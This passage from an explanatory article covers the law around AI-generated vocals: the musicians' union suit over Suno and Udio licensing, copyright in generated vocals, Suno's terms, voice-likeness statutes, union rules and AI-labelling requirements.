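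The American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner, alleging that the companies licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio, paid the musicians nothing and refused to say which recordings they had included. The union is relying on a "new use" clause in its recording agreement, which applies to recordings made since January 1954. Earlier versions go back to the 1940s, when Petrillo led the union.

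Under the clause, a company that uses a record for a purpose outside the agreement must pay the musicians what they would have earned by recording it for that purpose. If a record is used in a film, for example, the company pays the union's film rates. But the union has no rates for recording music to train AI. In August the companies argued that the question therefore belongs in contract negotiations, not a lawsuit, according to Houghton (2026) in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*.

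That is a reasonable argument about how much to pay, but a less convincing reason to withhold the list of recordings, because the clause also requires companies to notify the union about new uses. In mid-September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the companies' request to dismiss the case.

Session singers wouldn't automatically benefit if the union won, because the agreement covers instrumental musicians and a different union, SAG-AFTRA, represents singers. Diplo could reasonably say that licensing hasn't saved the people his remark was about.

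### Who owns a track with a generated vocal

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office said that copyright protects what a person creates, including with the help of AI, but not material whose expression the software determines. The Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control to count as authors, however many times they revise the prompts.

The courts have settled only the easiest copyright question, which is whether an AI system can be the sole author of a work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image on that basis. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Jason Allen's lawsuit in Colorado raises the harder question of whether a person can become an author by prompting an AI. Allen says he used more than 600 prompts to make an image, and argues that this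 work makes him its author.

Suppose a producer writes a lyric and a melody, plays and records the backing himself, and uses Suno for the lead vocal. In the United States, he would probably have these rights:

| Part of the track | Can he own the copyright? |
|---|---|
| Lyric and melody | Yes, as a musical work |
| Backing | Yes, as a sound recording |
| Generated vocal performance | No, but the words and tune in it remain his |
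| Choosing the best of twenty takes | No, choosing a take doesn't make him its author |
| Editing and mixing | Yes, but only in his own creative changes and arrangement |

To register the track, he has to disclose the generated vocal, because a lead vocal is more than a trivial part of the track. On the application, he would claim the "lyrics, music and recorded backing" and exclude the "AI-generated vocal performance". If he also wanted protection for his editing, he would have to describe it. He shouldn't list Suno as an author. If he knowingly hides the vocal's origin, he risks losing the registration, which he would normally need before suing for infringement in the United States.

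The lack of copyright in the vocal matters most if someone extracts it and puts it over a different beat. Because this producer wrote the song, he could still object to the use of his words and melody. If he had bought the song from another writer, that writer or a publisher could object, but he would have no copyright in the vocal to enforce. If he hired a singer for $150, she would normally sign a contract giving him the rights to her performance, so he could stop others from copying the vocal.

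The Copyright Office gives little legal weight to the taste that Diplo thinks sets experienced producers apart. It compares choosing among AI outputs a person can't control to tending a living garden. A producer who combines phrases from several takes, moves words and adds harmonies has a better copyright claim, but only to the arrangement and the changes.

Voice conversion can give a producer stronger rights because a person supplies the performance. In 2024 the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been severely limited since a stroke, released "Where That Came From". James Dupré sang the song, and software changed his voice to Travis's. The Copyright Office registered the recording, treating the AI as a tool. A producer who only hums a melody for Suno to sing would own the melody, but probably not any phrasing that Suno added.

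The answer may differ in other countries. British law, for instance, protects sound recordings without requiring them to be original in the way a song must be, so a generated vocal has a better chance of protection there.

None of this helps demo singers much. Nobody needs to own the vocals on a demo if a star will re-record them, so copyright gives producers the least reason to hire singers for demo work, where Suno has spread fastest.

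### What Suno's terms add

In late 2025, Suno's terms gave paying subscribers whatever rights the company had in their songs and let them use the songs commercially. Free users could use theirs only noncommercially. But Suno didn't promise that any copyright existed. After the Warner deal, Suno told subscribers on its help pages that they generally weren't considered the owners of their songs, because Suno had generated the output.

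These statements are less contradictory than they look. Suno can agree not to claim a subscriber's song, but it can't give him a copyright that the law doesn't recognize. Its agreement with him also doesn't bind a stranger who copies the vocal. The terms warned that other users might receive similar results and gave Suno broad permission to use what people uploaded.

A generated vocal could cause trouble when a producer sells the track. Recording contracts often require him to promise that the work is original and that he can transfer exclusive rights. He should tell the record company about the vocal before making that promise. Some companies may accept it, but others may pay less or ask him to hire a singer for the final version.

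Distribution may get harder too. According to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*, Universal has sued DistroKid, a company that sends independent musicians' tracks to streaming services. If the suit succeeds, distributors may check more carefully where vocals come from.

### Laws that protect a voice

Copyright in a recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates the singer. State laws on the commercial use of a person's identity offer some protection. Bette Midler won an important case in 1988 after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial.

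Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 1, 2024, applies this idea to AI. It protects any voice, real or simulated, that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. People who distribute software whose main purpose is making unauthorized copies of voices or likenesses can also be liable. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

The law gives Justin Bieber much more protection than an anonymous session singer. If a generated vocal doesn't sound like anyone in particular, no singer can claim the producer used her voice. Jacob Durrett's friend, whose voice he keeps hearing in Suno's output, might have a claim, but she would have to show that listeners could identify her. Even the Nashville writers who put a star's voice on a demo may avoid some of the law's restrictions if they play it only in private.

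A California law that took effect in 2025 can invalidate a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The clause is at risk if it doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating for her nor a union agreement covering the issue. A singer who signed a vague release without either protection might therefore be able to stop a producer from replacing her with a replica of her voice at the next session. But the law doesn't help her if the producer uses a different voice.

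The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right to control digital replicas of one's voice and likeness, and a procedure for getting unauthorized replicas removed from websites. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of the year.

Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians filed a class action against Suno on August 31, 2026, that tests how far state laws reach. They say their claims don't depend on copyright. They accuse Suno of indexing music by artists' names and reproducing their styles, according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026). Suno's Jack Brody has denied that the company labels its training data by artist name, so its internal records could be important evidence.

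*The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno* (Costa, 2026) reported that the Chicks and 15 other plaintiffs joined the suit in November. Their best argument concerns imitations that listeners would recognize. Nobody owns a general style such as country harmony, and a rule that let famous singers control a style could also stop other human singers from performing in it.

### What the singers' union negotiated

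SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the major record companies gained its first AI rules in 2024 and runs through the end of 2026. It defines "artist" and "singer" as human. Before releasing a recording with a digital copy of a singer's voice, a company must get her clear consent, tell her how it will use the copy and pay her at least a minimum fee.

These rules make it harder to replace a singer with an imitation of herself. The protections the union announced don't ban generated vocals that imitate nobody. The agreement also doesn't bind independent producers who haven't signed it, so they can pay for a Suno subscription and avoid both the session fee and the union's rules.

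A union singer can also lose later income. American law reserves 2.5% of certain royalties from satellite and internet radio for singers who aren't the featured artist, and a generated vocal gives no singer a claim on that share. If those services owed $10,000 for a group of recordings, $250 would go into the singers' fund.

### Who has to label a generated vocal

The EU's AI Act requires song generators to mark their output in a form that computers can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2. Tools that only assist with ordinary editing are exempt, so pitch correction shouldn't need a mark.

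The producer has a narrower duty to tell the public about AI audio that resembles a real person and could pass as authentic. If the work is obviously artistic, he can do this in a way that doesn't spoil it, perhaps with a line in the credits. He generally doesn't have to disclose a generated singer who resembles no real person.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated audio to carry both a notice people can perceive and hidden information in the file. California set August 2, 2026, the same start date as the EU, for its requirement that large AI services embed hidden information in the audio they generate. New York has required advertisers to disclose AI performers since June 2026 but exempts audio advertisements, an important source of work for session singers.

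A hidden mark may not survive once a producer separates the vocal, edits it and mixes it with his own beat. In Europe, he would usually have no legal duty to tell listeners that the voice on a dance record was generated, provided it didn't resemble a real singer's.
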